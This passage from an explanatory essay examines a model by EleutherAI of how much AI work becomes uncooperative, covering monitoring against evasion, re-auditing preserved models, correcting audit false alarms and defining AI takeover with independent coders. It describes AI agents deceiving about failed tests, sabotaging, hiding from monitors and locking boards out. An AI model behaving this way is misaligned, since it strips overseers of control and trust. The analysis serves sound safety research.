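In the first equation, the uncooperative share moves towards its share of new work at a speed γ that depends on how fast new models replace old ones. In the second, *k* is the leakage rate, *r* is the rate of self-propagation and *x* is the fraction of uncooperative work that developers have learned to fix. *O* is the fraction they can observe, which depends on the accumulated stocks of monitoring, *m*, and evasion, *e*. In the last two equations, cooperative AI and people add to the stock of monitoring, while uncooperative AI adds to the stock of evasion with an advantage of *a*. Because repairs take time, *x* is smaller than *O* and settles at about 0.56 × *O*.

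A prime mark means the rate of change per unit of growth in AI labour, where one unit is growth by a factor of about 2.7. Because this rate is not measured over time, fast and slow automation lead to the same shares, but on different dates.

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed uncooperative share today | 2.5% | Rates of deception and sabotage that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported |
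| Fraction observed, *O*, today | 50% | Experiments with results from about 30% to 90% |
| True uncooperative share today | 5% | 2.5% ÷ 50% |
| Leakage, *k* | 0.062 | The value that would account for today's share and its trend |
| Self-propagation, *r* | 1 | An assumption that neither kind of work has an advantage |
| Advantage of evasion, *a* | 2 | Judgement, with 10 also possible |

With these values, the uncooperative share settles near 25 per cent. To check this by hand, suppose that human labour has become negligible and 25 of every 100 units of AI labour are uncooperative. Those 25 reproduce themselves, and the other 75 leak 0.062 × 75, or about 4.7 units, which makes 29.7 uncooperative units. About 34 per cent of the 29.7 units are observed by monitoring and about 19 per cent can be fixed by developers, so about 24 remain. Some fixes discard work altogether, which leaves about 96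 units in total. The uncooperative share is therefore still 24 ÷ 96, or 25 per cent.

EleutherAI treats any share above 10 per cent as high-risk, but admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It also considers the model less informative above the threshold, because large amounts of uncooperative labour might fight the rest or alarm people into spending more on safety. The central result of 25 per cent is in that range, so it is better evidence that the share exceeds 10 per cent than that it stops at 25 per cent.

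The result also depends heavily on *r*. If uncooperative work propagates itself only 3 to 4 per cent more effectively than EleutherAI assumes, it takes over completely. This tipping point is well inside the range of 0.85 to 1.35 that EleutherAI used for *r* when it sampled possible futures, and there is little evidence about the true value. Changing *r* alone would keep the share below 10 per cent only if *r* fell below 0.7. Halving the leakage, tripling the effort on monitoring or fixing known faults six times as fast would also keep the share below 10 per cent.

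An even larger doubt is that the model treats all misbehaviour observed today as self-propagating, although an agent that lies about a failed test usually does nothing to make its successors lie. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5 per cent. David Johnston, the model's main author, says that its predictions are not at all robust and that he gives them little weight. He values the model more as a first step towards a warning system.

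For that purpose, the sampled futures are more informative than the central one. About 35 per cent of them stay below the 10 per cent line. That share is 60 per cent among futures in which observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour catches up with human labour, and 29 per cent among those in which it is higher. Observed misbehaviour works as a signal because uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding, so a sudden increase should be visible for a while. A slow increase may never be visible. For every good future in the sample there is a bad one that looks almost the same, and EleutherAI concludes that "a clean record never certifies safety".

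The uncooperative share of work changes smoothly in the model, even when AI labour overtakes human labour. If real developers lose control this smoothly, no event will mark the date, which will depend on a threshold that somebody chose in advance. The model also measures how much work is uncooperative, not whether the developer can halt it. A developer could have 25 per cent uncooperative work and still be able to halt all of it, so the uncooperative share cannot replace the halt test.

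### Auditing old models again

The model needs the true rate of misbehaviour, including misbehaviour nobody has noticed. EleutherAI defines uncooperative behaviour as whatever sufficiently mature later audits would flag in a *frozen* model, one that developers have preserved unchanged, together with its software and the setting in which it worked. EleutherAI reasons that a hidden fault in today's model may be easy to find with the tools of 2029.

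Suppose the invented developer preserves 1,000 tasks its agents carried out in 2026. An audit that year flags 25 of them. Better audits of the same tasks flag 38 in 2027, 47 in 2028 and 50 in 2029, and later ones find hardly any more. The true figure is probably about 50, so the 2026 audit probably found about half. The developer can use that share to judge how much its current audits are likely to miss.

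Anthropic's published reports on its models give some support to the first part of this pattern. Anthropic uses an auditing tool called Petri to score models for misaligned behaviour, and the same model tends to score higher with newer versions of the tool. The scores have not yet levelled off. They are also ratings from 1 to 10, not rates, and the AI models used as judges changed from one report to the next.

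EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter guide to the model, recommends that developers keep old weights, audit tools and working conditions so that such audits remain possible. The working conditions are hard to keep because agents search the web, and nobody can preserve all of it. Even with a perfect archive, a plateau may mean either that there is nothing left to find or that auditors have stopped getting better at looking.

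The delay is a more serious problem for anyone who has to act. By the time a board learns in 2029 how much its auditors missed in the company's 2026 models, the company has already built several generations of models on them. EleutherAI suggests that developers could use older, better-understood systems to build new ones. This would make the delay less dangerous, but a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to do it.

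### More alarms from the same behaviour

A newer audit may also flag more tasks because its threshold for flagging them is lower. The equations include the share of misbehaviour that monitoring catches but not false alarms, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Suppose 20 of 1,000 preserved tasks really involve misbehaviour.

| | Older audit | Newer audit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 3% |
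| Real cases flagged, out of 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Innocent tasks flagged, out of 980 | About 10 | About 29 |
| Total flagged | About 26 | About 47 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62% | 38% |

The total rises from 26 to 47 although the tasks are the same. Someone who took every flag as a real case would conclude that the older audit had missed nearly half the misbehaviour, when it had missed a fifth. If each new audit flags tasks more readily than the last, the totals may never level off, and the developer will keep raising its estimate of past misbehaviour for no good reason.

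An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.0258 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.02 for the older audit and (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02 for the newer one, so both results match the 20 cases in 1,000.

The error rates are hard to learn. People can estimate false alarms by closely examining a random sample of the flagged tasks. They can estimate detection by planting faults among the tasks and counting how many the audit finds. Small mistakes in these rates matter when misbehaviour is rare. If the auditor believes that the newer audit's false-alarm rate is 2 per cent when it is really 3, the formula gives 31 cases instead of 20. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those a capable agent hides, in which case the auditor will overestimate detection and underestimate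 misbehaviour.

Auditing old models can still be useful despite this objection, but auditors need to publish error rates and the number of flags that people have confirmed, because a count of flags is of little use without both.

### Testing the definitions with independent coders

Better measurements will not help if two people can disagree about whether the same facts amount to a takeover. The definitions also need to be tested, by having several people apply them separately to the same cases.

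Uuk and colleagues did something similar when they assessed the research on loss of control. Three of them independently judged each study against a fixed list of questions, such as whether its conditions differed from real use, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They then asked how a stricter or more generous rater would have scored the studies. The verdict on strategic deception stayed at least "weakly plausible" either way, but the verdict on agency ranged from "speculative" to "highly plausible". That range is more informative than the majority verdict alone, which is the same whether the raters split two to one or all agreed.

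They also disclose that AI models helped to identify problems in the studies, and that nothing strictly prevented the raters from seeing the models' notes before scoring. Raters who have read the same notes may agree because of the notes. Using several copies of one AI model to do the coding would create a similar problem, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

To test the definition of a takeover, coders would need written rules. As in the research on changes of regime, they should answer factual questions and leave the verdict to the rule:

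1. Who had the right to control the organisation, and under which document?
2. Who can now prevail on its most important matters?
3. What have those with the right done to regain control, and since when?
4. Have they succeeded, and at what cost?

A draft rule might be that a takeover has occurred if the party in the second answer has no right to control the organisation and serious attempts to remove that party have failed for seven days. Applying the rule to borderline cases shows where it needs revising.

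| Case | Verdict under the draft rule | What the case reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Agents lock the board out, and engineers remove them an hour before the seven days are up. | Not a takeover | Coders should record the length of the lockout, because the verdict hides how close it was. |
| Agents run everything, and the board has not given an unwelcome order for a year. | Unclear | The rule needs a separate verdict of "untested". |
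| A dismissed chief executive stays on because a court has suspended her dismissal. | Not a takeover | A right can be temporary, so the first question needs a date. |
| The board can regain control only by destroying the company's best model. | Unclear | The rule must state what cost is acceptable. |

Suppose two coders then apply the rule separately to 40 cases, some real and some invented.

| | Second coder: takeover | Second coder: no takeover |
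|---|---|---|
| First coder: takeover | 8 | 4 |
| First coder: no takeover | 4 | 24 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 cases, or 80 per cent. But they would have agreed on many of them by luck. Each coder found a takeover in 12 cases, or 30 per cent. If they had assigned their verdicts at random in these proportions, both would have said "takeover" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of cases and "no takeover" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent, which makes 58 per cent agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieved:

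κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The coders' kappa of 0.52 means they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. That may be enough for exploratory research, but it is too low for a rule that decides whether a company must report to a regulator.

Kappa can also be misleading when takeovers are rare. If two coders agreed that one case was a takeover and 35 were not, and each identified two takeovers that the other did not, they would agree 90 per cent of the time, but kappa would be only about 0.28. The set of cases should therefore include many likely takeovers and borderline events, even though these are rare in practice, and the results should include the full table of the coders' classifications as well as kappa.

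The eight disagreements are more useful than the score. If six of them concern boards that never tried to regain control, the remedy is to let coders give a verdict of "untested". New coders should then apply the revised rule to new cases, because a rule adjusted to fit the 40 old cases will do well on them.

Coders could agree perfectly on a bad definition, such as one that counts every change of chief executive as a takeover. Uuk and colleagues face a similar limit, because there is no independent standard for validating their verdicts on loss of control. Drills offer a partial check on definitions of control. If coders judge from documents and interviews that ten developers can stop their models, and four of the ten then fail an unannounced halt test, the coders were using a definition of something other than control.
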